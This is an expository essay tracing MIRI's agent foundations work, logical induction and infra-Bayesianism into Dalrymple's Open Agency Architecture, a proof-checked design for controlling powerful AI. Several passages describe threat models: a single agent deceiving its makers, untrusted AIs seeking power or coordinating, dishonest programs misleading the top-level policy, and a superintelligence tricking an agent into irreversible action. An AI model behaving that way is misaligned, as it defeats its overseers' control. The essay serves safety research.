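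In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) wrote that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic, and that building it out of theorem provers that reason about themselves is "in no way the goal". MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for handling statements such as "this program outputs 7", and was willing to switch to better ones when they appeared. Soares also agreed with a reviewer that people will most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. In 2017 he added that he did not expect the code of an AGI to need a literal proof of safety before it was worth running. MIRI kept one practical interest in proof. It hoped that the work in HOL4 would encourage verification researchers to develop tools for the safety-critical parts of AI systems that change as they run.

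All this is hard to reconcile with the 2013 slogan that an AI without a proof definitely would not work. MIRI may have changed its mind, but Muehlhauser's caveats at the time suggest that at least part of the explanation is that the slogan was always looser than it sounded.

The claim about confusion is easier to defend, since it could be true even if no AI ever proves a theorem, but it is much harder to check. A proof either works or doesn't, whereas people can disagree for years about whether a theory has made them less confused. Yudkowsky anticipated this difficulty in an email that Soares later published. He predicted that the ideas that would matter for a safe AI would have cores simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that they would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem. He took a hard proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". He may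 have been right, but this leaves outsiders little basis for judging the programme, because neither easy nor difficult results would count against it.

### The 2016 review

To judge MIRI's work, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes included AI risk, asked MIRI in 2016 for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: "Inductive Coherence", "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", Vanessa Kosoy's unfinished "Optimal Predictors", and an unpublished result called logical induction.

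Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics took part. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the sample was biased towards newer staff, whose work it had requested partly because Christiano had collaborated with MIRI on some of the older results. The sample also contained nothing on corrigibility or value specification.

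The reflection paper did best, although Soares had given it only a 10% chance of a good outside review. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an outside expert's estimate that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The expert called the results an important milestone. But nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself, and Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built the proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need.

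Two of the advisers also reviewed this paper, and both doubted that proof was a good model of how an AI would reason. One thought that an agent reasoning with probabilities could trust itself based on the kind of evidence people have about their own reliability, so the paradoxes of self-reference would probably not be a problem for it. The other expected AI systems to work mainly by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. This adviser added that a finite hierarchy of systems would probably be enough if somebody did build a theorem-proving AI. Neither thought the work worthless, and the first wrote that anyone who considered the case "open-and-shut" had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument.

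Soares agreed with much of this but still thought the obstacle worth studying. He argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that fails, the approximation will probably fail too, and that problems with self-reference are not limited to logic. MIRI saw the Löbian obstacle as a sign that the best available theory of reasoning was missing something, and hoped that studying it would show what. This is a reasonable way to do science, but the gap in the theory matters for safety only if it corresponds to a likely fault in real machines. Soares himself pointed out that people more or less manage to trust themselves without any such theory, which is some evidence against that correspondence. He thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning an AI whose reasoning nobody understood in principle, and more hopeful that basic research could change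 which kind of AI came first.

The other published papers fared worse. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results of "Asymptotic Convergence" in a day or two. Another found gaps in its proof, and MIRI issued clarifications. The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" objected that it only guarantees what a reasoner will believe eventually. With limited computing time, such a reasoner could be certain of something it had not proved. An academic added that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially. Soares replied that earlier ideals of this kind could not be computed at all, so even double-exponential time was progress.

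Open Philanthropy concluded that the five results together amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That view depended as much on a prediction about how AI would be developed as on a judgement of the mathematics, and the later success of deep learning has made that scenario look more likely.

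Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. In August 2016 it gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It made the grant partly because MIRI had written about AI alignment as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment of the work. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about the work.

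### Logical induction

Soares conceded that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was particularly compelling alone. They were interesting because their methods were hard to combine. For example, nobody can check whether the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is 7. A sensible reasoner would give that claim a probability of about one in ten and make the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to one. The method in "Asymptotic Convergence" learns patterns, such as how often each digit turns up. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations, such as the fact that a digit cannot be both 7 and 3. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible.

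Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016, does both. It works like a betting market. Each mathematical claim has a share that is worth a dollar if the claim is true, so the share's price serves as the claim's probability. The traders are computer programs, and a theorem prover outputs new results as it finds them. Every day the algorithm sets prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the market kept charging 30 cents for shares in claims like the one about π, of which only one in ten is true, a simple program that always sold those shares would make unlimited profits, so the price has to settle near ten cents.

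Logical induction relies less on proof than MIRI's tiling agents, which could not act without one. A logical inductor uses proofs as evidence but forms sensible beliefs long before it has them, which MIRI described as a method that "outpaces deduction". It also has a kind of self-trust, because it gives weight to the beliefs it expects to hold later and in the long run becomes confident that its axioms will not produce a contradiction within any number of steps that a program can specify. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because a high probability is not a proof. But the adviser's complaint about "Inductive Coherence" also applies to logical induction. It guarantees good beliefs only in the long run, with no useful deadline, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on real problems.

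### Dewey's doubts

Dewey, giving his own view in 2017, agreed with MIRI that the existing ideal theories of reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about an advanced AI if nobody could describe what it was doing in a way that justified confidence. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide such a description.

Dewey could find no case in which a complete theory of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The obvious candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act in any computable environment. Two accomplished researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired them, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. He also noted that few AI researchers had taken up highly reliable agent designs, although some had adopted other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility. He knew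 this was imperfect evidence against the research, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, and he thought that was a significant advance in philosophy.

Dewey saw more promise in training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The AI would not have to imitate human judgement perfectly, since even a vague idea of what people want is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. It could also check with people when unsure. If the missing theory did matter, Dewey expected that some of the resulting faults would probably appear first in weaker systems, and that researchers looking for them could then go back to the theory.

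He put the chance that a mature theory of highly reliable agents would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if researchers did little other work on alignment, and at about 10% if they did a reasonable amount. These were personal estimates, and some of his colleagues and advisers disagreed with parts of the argument. Even at 10%, he wanted somebody to do the research, because few other funders would pay for it, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size to do it.

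Soares answered with an example from the C programming language. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. The decision looked minor, but it has caused security holes for decades. Soares feared that designing an AGI would involve similar choices, which better theory would help people get right. The example also partly supports Dewey's view, since programmers discovered the flaw through experience. But they have never eliminated it, and MIRI was worried about that kind of mistake.

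### Larger grants, mostly for other research

The doubts did not stop the funding from growing.

| Open Philanthropy's award to MIRI | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

These awards add up to about $14.6 million. According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 award included $1.46 million from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, the 2020 award covered roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years, which implies annual spending of about $7.3 million.

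Logical induction was largely responsible for the jump in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* credits a very positive review of it by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of that standing who was interested in AI safety and comparably excited about MIRI's mathematics. It now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, but it remained sceptical because of the opinions and arguments of most of its advisers. In 2019 and 2020, a committee set the grant amounts by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy reported that its view of the pros and cons was much the same as before.

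The two later grants are also weak evidence about highly reliable agent designs because MIRI was by then working mostly on other things. In July 2016 it had announced plans to give about half its time to a second agenda, on machine learning. From 2017, as MIRI recalled in 2024, its main focus was a set of "engineering-heavy" directions. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* lists among these a search for new low-level foundations for optimisation and a search for parts of cognition that people could make transparent.

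In December 2020 Soares reported that the newer research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI was scaling back that research but continued its older work on agent foundations.

That line of work had itself moved further from proof. In late 2018 Garrabrant and Abram Demski published *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays that Rice and Manheim recommend as the most comprehensive account of highly reliable agent designs. The essays contrast a video game player, who sits outside the game and can in principle hold a complete model of it, with a real agent, which is smaller than its world and made of the same material. Other things in the world can therefore copy, predict or change the agent. The essays trace four groups of problems to this situation: how to make decisions, how to model a world too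 large to represent in full, how to delegate to a successor, and how to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole. The Löbian obstacle is one of several difficulties with delegation. Garrabrant and Demski try to state clearly what nobody yet understands, much as Soares and Fallenstein had said theory should, and do not offer a design or a method of certification.

Mathematical work on proofs continued. Andrew Critch of MIRI extended Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources, and used it to show how programs with limited time to search for proofs could cooperate as the two FairBots do. But MIRI (2020) named two other projects as the most interesting research it had published that year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, a mathematical treatment of the different ways to divide a world into an agent and its environment. The other was infra-Bayesianism, in which Kosoy and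 Alexander Appel studied agents that cannot settle on a single probability distribution for their world.

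## 2013 to 2021: from proofs to sets of probability distributions

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a set of them. It passed into the later programmes more directly than any other mathematics from agent foundations. Dalrymple's plan of December 2022 called for an "infra-Bayesian" model of the world, but it relied mainly on the theory's simplest object, the credal set, which other researchers had already discovered several times.

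### Judging a policy by its worst case

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them, and "closed" means that the set includes its edges. For one coin toss, a credal set is a range, such as a chance of heads from 40% to 60%. Credal sets are suited to representing what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability.

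Suppose an AI can follow either of two policies (rules for what to do in each situation), and the chance of a serious failure must stay below 1%. The engineers have two models of the world and do not know which is right.

| Policy | Failure rate in model 1 | Failure rate in model 2 | 90/10 average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% | 5% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.53% | 0.8% |

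An engineer who thinks model 1 is 90% likely to be right would average the figures, weighted by probability, and pass both policies. An engineer who goes by the worst case would reject A, which fails one time in 20 if model 2 is right. The average also depends on the probability given to each model, which may be a guess. If model 2 is given a probability of 20%, A's average rises to 1.08% and A fails that test too.

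The credal set in this example contains the two models and all their weighted averages. The averages do not change the verdict, because an average of two failure rates never exceeds the higher one. A narrower set could change it. If the engineers had good reason to put the probability of model 2 between 5% and 15%, A's worst case would be about 0.84% and A would pass. The set therefore needs to be wide enough to include the truth but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass.

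### A sentence about its own probability

Convex sets of distributions appeared in MIRI's work as early as 2013, but for a different purpose. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz wanted a way around a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true. MIRI announced in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) that the four had found a "loophole", which was to give the language a symbol for probability instead of truth.

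Let P be a function that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. Now take the sentence G, "P assigns this sentence a probability below 30%". If P assigned G less than 30% and knew it, P would have to be certain of G. If P assigned G 30% or more and knew it, P would have to be certain that G is false. No P can therefore know its own values exactly. The four mathematicians asked for slightly less, namely that for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

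if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P("φ") < *b*) = 1.

P can now assign G a probability of exactly 30%. It assigns a probability of 100% to the statement that this value lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, and does the same for any narrower limits around 30%. But it can still assign a probability of 30% to the statement that the value falls just below 30%, as G requires.

It remains to show that some P satisfies the principle for every sentence at once. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's guide to the paper, sketches the proof:

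1. Take any candidate function, P′, and list all the true statements of the form "P′ assigns φ a probability between *a* and *b*".
2. Collect every coherent probability function that is certain of everything on the list, reading the symbol P as P′. Call this set f(P′).
3. Look for a P that belongs to its own set, f(P). Such a P is certain of the right statements about itself.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a P exists if each f(P′) is convex and nonempty and a few other conditions hold. The sets are convex because if two functions both assign probability 1 to a statement, so does any weighted average of them.

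The sentence G shows why convexity matters. Every function in f(P′) assigns G 100% if P′ assigns it less than 30%, and 0% if P′ assigns it more than 30%. If 100% and 0% were the only options, no function in f(P′) could assign G the same probability as P′ does. But when P′ assigns G exactly 30%, f(P′) contains a function for each probability of G from 0% to 100%, including 30%.

The proof uses the convex sets as a step, but the reasoner ends up with one function, P, and never considers a worst case. The result did not remove the Löbian obstacle. The proof doesn't give a way to compute P, and if P were certain of its own reflection principle, a contradiction would follow. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P cannot even assign positive probability to its own coherence together with a version of the principle. According to *Reflective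 probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, such a P also puts all its probability on "non-standard" versions of arithmetic, which contain infinitely large numbers besides the ordinary ones.

### Learning part of a pattern

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI when the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed her, used convex sets of probability distributions to describe what a reasoner does not know. She was concerned with realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses a Bayesian agent starts with is true. Most guarantees that such an agent will learn to act well rely on this assumption, but an agent smaller than its world cannot meet it because it cannot describe that world in full. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that the existing theory could manage without the assumption for an agent's predictions but not for its actions.

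Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, considered a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before, while the others follow no pattern the forecaster could learn. The forecaster may have no correct hypothesis about the whole sequence, but it can still learn the repetition. Kosoy represented this partial knowledge by the convex set of all distributions in which the repetition holds, which she called an incomplete model. She proved that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, there is a forecaster whose predictions come to agree with every true model on the list.

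The proof uses the method of logical induction, MIRI's betting market for mathematical claims. For each incomplete model, Kosoy introduced gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a profit. In the long run, it can do this only if its forecasts fit the true models. A generalisation of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

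Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff induction, a standard ideal of prediction, can fail to learn even this simple pattern of repeated bits. Kusum then studies a version that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. In these results, an incomplete model gives an upper and a lower limit for the probability of each next bit. If the limits are correct, the predictor's forecasts almost surely converge to the permitted range. The expected total of its squared errors also has a ceiling that depends on the length of the shortest program that computes the limits.

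### From forecasts to actions

In August 2020, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor), extended the idea to agents that act. Appel had planned a short summary of Kosoy's earlier posts, but the details did not work and took five months to fix. Kosoy contributed almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote them up and completed the proofs.

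In their theory, a hypothesis is roughly a set of possible environments. The agent chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed reward, as though an adversary called Murphy would look at the policy and then pick the worst environment in the set. It is difficult to update the set when the agent learns something.

Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails never hurts, which leaves two plans:

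| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent should therefore always say "tails". But suppose the coin lands heads and the agent reconsiders. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so the agent has learned nothing about which one it is in. Either answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both guarantee only 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its best plan.

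The solution is to record what the agent could have expected if the coin had landed tails. The tails half of the plan was worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back restores the figures in the table, and the agent says "tails". Kosoy and Appel therefore pair each distribution in the set with a number for the reward expected on paths that did not happen, and let the probabilities add up to less or more than one. Sets of these pairs that meet certain conditions are called infradistributions. Credal sets are a special case of infradistributions, much as a single distribution is a special case of a credal set. The full theory also uses "belief functions", which assign such a set to every policy the agent might follow.

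The theory can also handle environments that predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one, which holds a thousand dollars. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described this as a case of non-realizability. The predictor simulates the agent, so the agent cannot also simulate the predictor without circularity.

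Kosoy and Appel's "Nirvana trick" turns this into a choice between two ordinary environments, one where the predictor has filled the box and one where it has left the box empty. If the agent acts against the prediction, it receives an infinite reward. Murphy tries to minimize the reward, so it always picks the environment where the prediction is correct. The agent therefore gets a million dollars if it takes one box and only a thousand if it takes both. The decision theory that MIRI had studied with programs like FairBot thus became part of a theory of learning. Kosoy told Petillo that she had reached infra-Bayesianism through that decision theory and the problem of logical uncertainty, and saw the more general motivation only afterwards.

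Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that they built on older work on imprecise probability, the study of probabilities known only within limits. Their main additions are an update rule that keeps an agent to its own best plan, a way to model environments that respond to the agent's policy, and a theory of when such agents can learn. Kosoy later developed the learning theory in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which gives upper and lower bounds on how much reward an agent loses while it learns which of several options to choose. MIRI and ARIA helped fund a further paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

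### An agent without a fixed place in the world

Infra-Bayesianism still assumes a sharp division between an agent and its environment. Kosoy and Appel dropped this assumption in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). A physical theory does not mention any particular observer, so an agent that believes one also needs "bridge rules" that connect the state of the universe to what the agent observes. These rules can be more complicated than the laws of physics, and they also create a security risk. A hostile superintelligence could run simulations of the agent and make "I am in a simulation" a simpler hypothesis than the truth. If the agent came to believe this hypothesis, the superintelligence could trick it into taking an irreversible action.

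A physicalist agent has joint beliefs about the physical world and about what every program would output. It applies a construction called the bridge transform to these beliefs to work out which programs the universe is running. It can then find its place in the world by finding where its own code runs. An agent that is certain of a program's output cannot meaningfully ask whether the universe is running that program. The transform therefore needs sets of distributions, because with ordinary probabilities it would imply that more or less every program is always running.

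In this theory, an agent assigns value to computations and can never count it as a loss when more of them run. Kosoy accepts the strange consequence that, for such an agent, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome and adding another world can never make things worse. When a reader objected that people can easily imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy answered that she did not know how to fit human values into the theory. She later called this the strongest objection to the theory, though the theory remained her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

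### What Dalrymple took

Dalrymple explains in the first footnote of *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that "infra-Bayesian" mostly means the use of credal sets. He credits Choquet, Dempster and Shafer, Williams, and Kosoy and Appel, among others, with discovering versions of the theory, under names including "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes".

The footnote gives a technical reason for the choice. Realistic models mix nondeterministic steps, like the passenger's choice of floor in the lift, with steps whose probability is known, as it might be for the failure of a worn latch. According to Dalrymple, it had recently become clear that convex sets of distributions are the "canonical monad" for combining them, which means roughly that they are the standard way to chain such steps together so that the result is always the same kind of object. Category theorists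 had identified what the different discoverers' versions had in common and connected it to existing methods of model checking.

Dalrymple left out infra-Bayesian physicalism, although the footnote describes something like it as promising and probably necessary for a full solution to alignment. The plan was for a stopgap AI that would prevent catastrophe while people worked on the philosophy. Dalrymple expected a physicalist agent to be aware of its own situation and to pursue consequences of unlimited scope, and so to violate conservative safety requirements. It would probably also need more computation than an agent whose boundary and bridge rules people had specified.

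One reader who summarised the plan thought much of its difficulty lay in choosing the set. The set has to be wide enough to include a model that exposes any harmful scheme, but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. The reader argued that if this is possible, somebody should be able to show it in a toy example, and said that Dalrymple agreed and intended to produce one.

Dalrymple used the part of infra-Bayesianism that was already widely known, in a form that category theorists had refined, and did not rely on Kosoy and Appel's new additions. The mathematics is therefore better described as sharing a source with their theory than as derived from it. Researchers outside agent foundations have also turned to credal sets for their own reasons. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), for example, uses them because the data that a trained model receives in use often differ from its training data.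 The footnote also cites the 2013 result and describes convex sets as its central concept, but that link is weak because the sets there helped to find a single distribution and did not represent uncertainty.

The reasons for using credal sets make a stronger case for inheritance. Dalrymple thought a formal model would quite likely have to represent Knightian uncertainty explicitly to be good enough for proofs about the real world, and saw this as a difference from the published proposals of the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Kosoy had started from a similar point, that no agent can have a complete and correct model of a world larger than itself. Dalrymple could have found credal sets in any of several older fields, but chose to introduce them to alignment researchers using Kosoy and Appel's name for them.

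## December 2022: the Open Agency Architecture

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, thought that people who worried about advanced AI too often pictured it as a single agent. Such an agent has its own goals and carries out its own plans, which nobody else may be able to read, so its makers face one powerful machine that may be deceiving them. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* suggests dividing the work as an organisation would. People state a goal, and several AI models propose plans for reaching it. Other models criticise and compare the proposals to help people choose. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others monitor the results.

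Drexler had in mind tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which take many skills and a long time, though a single agent could still drive a car. He divides the work by role, and one very capable model could fill several roles or even all of them. Safety comes from how the roles fit together. The planner has to write its plan down for other systems to follow, so people can read it too, and every task has a budget and a deadline. Drexler does not offer a guarantee, but he hopes that imperfect alignment methods will be good enough if no single failure can do much damage.

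David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* on 20 December 2022. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie write that he took the name and many of the broad ideas from Drexler. Dalrymple's main addition was to require proof. The planner works inside a formal model of the world, and nobody runs its plan until a verifier has shown that the plan meets a formal specification in that model.

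Dalrymple had ties to both groups whose ideas this plan combines. Protocol Labs' *david dalrymple*, a profile by a former employer, describes him as a programmer and biophysicist who had helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin and often visited MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### A stopgap

Dalrymple wanted an AI system that would help to "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than doing nothing. The acute risk period is roughly the time during which somebody could build a disastrous AI and nothing would reliably prevent it. Ending it does not require an AI that humanity could trust with its whole future. Dalrymple would have preferred AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, and thought something more ambitious would be necessary in the long run, but feared AGI would arrive before anyone knew how to build such agents.

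The stopgap would still be enormously powerful. Dalrymple mentions an early phase in which it builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", and Kolly and Segerie suggest it might do anything from putting nanobots everywhere to deploying a very persuasive chatbot. The people in charge would choose what it does.

At the highest level, the architecture separates three jobs that a single agent would do together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting. Dalrymple's precedent was MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans its moves by looking ahead in that model. Dalrymple thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, at Go, so separating the jobs need not make a system weak.

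### From a model to a policy

Kolly and Segerie suggest electricity grids as an early trial of the method, and a grid is an easier example to follow than a plan for the whole world. Before any modelling, an agenda-setting system helps the people affected, or their representatives, agree on which outcomes and principles are open to negotiation.

AI services called modellers then turn scientific knowledge into a formal model. For the grid, they would describe the power stations, the lines, the weather and the demand for electricity. People review the modellers' work much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers specialise in finding events that the model allows but that would surprise an expert, such as a cable that carries twice its rated load for a month and stays cool. Such an event points to a gap in either the model or the expert's knowledge.

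The full model would need different laws at different scales. Kolly and Segerie explain that if a robot is doing a chemistry experiment, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, but it can usually ignore molecules in a room where nobody is doing chemistry. Because no one person could keep track of all this, a version-control system like those programmers use for large software projects would record every edit, who approved it, where reviewers defer to each other and where they have agreed to disagree.

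Other AI services, the elicitors, help people say what they want in the formal language of the model. Some elicitors look for events that satisfy every stated wish but that people would still hate. For example, a plan could prevent blackouts by permanently disconnecting a village if nobody had thought to ask for every home to have power. The wishes need their own version-control system because they depend on the model. If the modellers replace "power station" with five more precise categories, somebody has to update every wish about power stations.

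Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, then searches for policies that perform well in the model. It produces several policies by weighting the various wishes differently. The model is a large set of models, for the same reasons Dalrymple used credal sets, so a policy has to perform well even in the worst of them.

A verified simulator uses a method called branch and bound to find ways a policy could go wrong, and feeds them back into the training. Suppose that the chance of a blackout must stay below 1% in any weather. The simulator first calculates a ceiling for all weather at once and gets 4%. The policy may still be safe, because a ceiling that covers so many cases may be far above the true chance, so the simulator splits the cases. In warm weather the ceiling is 0.3%, which is low enough, but in cold weather it is 2%. When the simulator splits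 cold weather into windy and calm, the ceilings fall to 0.9% and 0.8%. These cases cover all the weather in the model, so the proof is complete.

Choosing the splits is difficult. Dividing the cases by day of the week might have achieved nothing, and a realistic model would offer countless useless splits like this. Dalrymple wanted highly capable AIs to suggest the splits. Nobody would have to trust these AIs, since a bad suggestion would waste computing time but couldn't make a false bound look true. The AIs would also have little chance to use their suggestions to seek power or coordinate with each other.

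Once several policies have passed, a bargaining solver works out how much each is worth to each group of people and picks one that is Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative would make one group better off without making another worse off. If one policy is worth 5 points to each of two towns and a second is worth 6 to each, the solver rejects the first. If a third is worth 9 to one town and 2 to the other, the solver must use a rule of fair bargaining to choose between it and the second. It may also use a lottery, with random numbers from a source that anyone can verify.

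People decide whether to go ahead. They receive reports on what the chosen policy would probably do and what would happen without it, then vote or use some other collective procedure. Kolly and Segerie add that researchers would examine the policy by the usual methods, such as trying to provoke it into bad behaviour.

The policy that finally acts is a manager that makes high-level decisions and delegates tasks, such as moving a robot's arm or talking to a patient. It trains narrower policies for these tasks, and each runs only briefly. A large group of separate programs estimates the state of the world from the sensors, so that a few faulty or dishonest programs could not easily mislead the top-level policy.

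In Dalrymple's architecture, a separate checker examines each policy, so the policies don't have to prove anything themselves. MIRI's tiling agents, by contrast, searched for a proof before each action.

### Whether the world fits in the model

Dalrymple listed four assumptions the plan depends on. One, the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that a set of conditions that people can understand would be enough to make a catastrophe unlikely. The other three concern the model, the proof and the time limits. Dalrymple found all of them plausible and expected that if any were false, people would find out before running the system, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

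The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people and AIs can build a model that a group of people can fully understand, in the way people understand existing science, and that is accurate enough about everything that matters for ending the acute risk period. MuZero is not evidence for this, since nobody trained its model to be readable. But Dalrymple thought the hypothesis much more plausible than the main alternative, which was to extract knowledge from a network trained to act.

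The argument depends on people being able to understand a model without understanding the best policy for it. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but the best way to play may be beyond anyone's understanding. Dalrymple therefore required people to understand only the model. If a learning system discovers more about the world than people can follow, the modellers discard the excess, and the planner uses only what is left. The policy can be incomprehensible to people because a model checker examines the whole network, including the parts they can't interpret.

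Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expected the model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Building it would involve going through about two million scientific papers, few of which would contain anything crucial. The model could leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry. If the AI might interfere with a particle-physics experiment, the checker should reject the policy without needing a complete theory of particles.

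A model may fail because people cannot understand any version that is accurate enough, because it needs too much computation, or because the set of models has to be so wide to include the real world that no useful policy passes. Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation of any size that used infra-Bayesian methods, and they proposed starting with a toy version of the video game *Super Mario*. They also reported a remark by Vanessa Kosoy, the theory's co-inventor, that only three people in the world fully understood her series of posts about it. That is a problem for a plan that needs experts from every science to review the model, although good software might hide most of the mathematics.

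Failures like these would show up early, as Dalrymple expected. A model that omits something nobody has thought of would be harder to notice. Every proof would succeed, and the error would appear only when the policy acted, so the promise of a mere flop is weakest in this case. The modellers that search for surprising events offer some protection, but only against surprises that can occur in the model. Kolly and Segerie concede that sets of probability distributions help with known gaps in people's knowledge but do not solve the problem of unknown ones.

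### Whether anyone can find the proof

Dalrymple's Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that developers could train policies so that a formally verified checker, sped up by clever AIs, can prove reliable limits on how badly the policies perform. The hypothesis also requires this to happen soon enough for the people capable of carrying out the plan to prefer it to whatever else they are doing.

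According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods for verifying neural networks could handle about a hundred artificial neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, largely thanks to branch and bound. But proving a property of a network on its own is much easier than proving a property of everything the network might do in a complicated world. Researchers had checked policies trained by reinforcement learning only in simple environments, such as Atari games.

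Kolly and Segerie describe an experiment that could test the hypothesis with few resources. Existing model checkers already use hand-written rules of thumb to decide what to try next. Researchers could record those decisions on many problems, train a language model to imitate them, and use it in place of the rules. They could then reward the model for solving problems quickly, much as a Go program is rewarded for winning. If the learned guidance stopped helping as the problems grew, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would also be false in practice if the method worked but came too late. In Kolly and Segerie's roadmap, AI companies commit themselves by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium starts work by 2029.

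Dalrymple's claim about detection holds up well here, because if the checker can't find a proof, there is no certificate and nobody runs the policy. That protects people only from this system, not from a competitor who doesn't require certificates.

### A reward with a deadline

Dalrymple's fourth assumption, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, is that developers can put a time limit on reinforcement learning so that agents that do well in training do not make irreversible changes. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this and had worked out the mathematics for a simple case.

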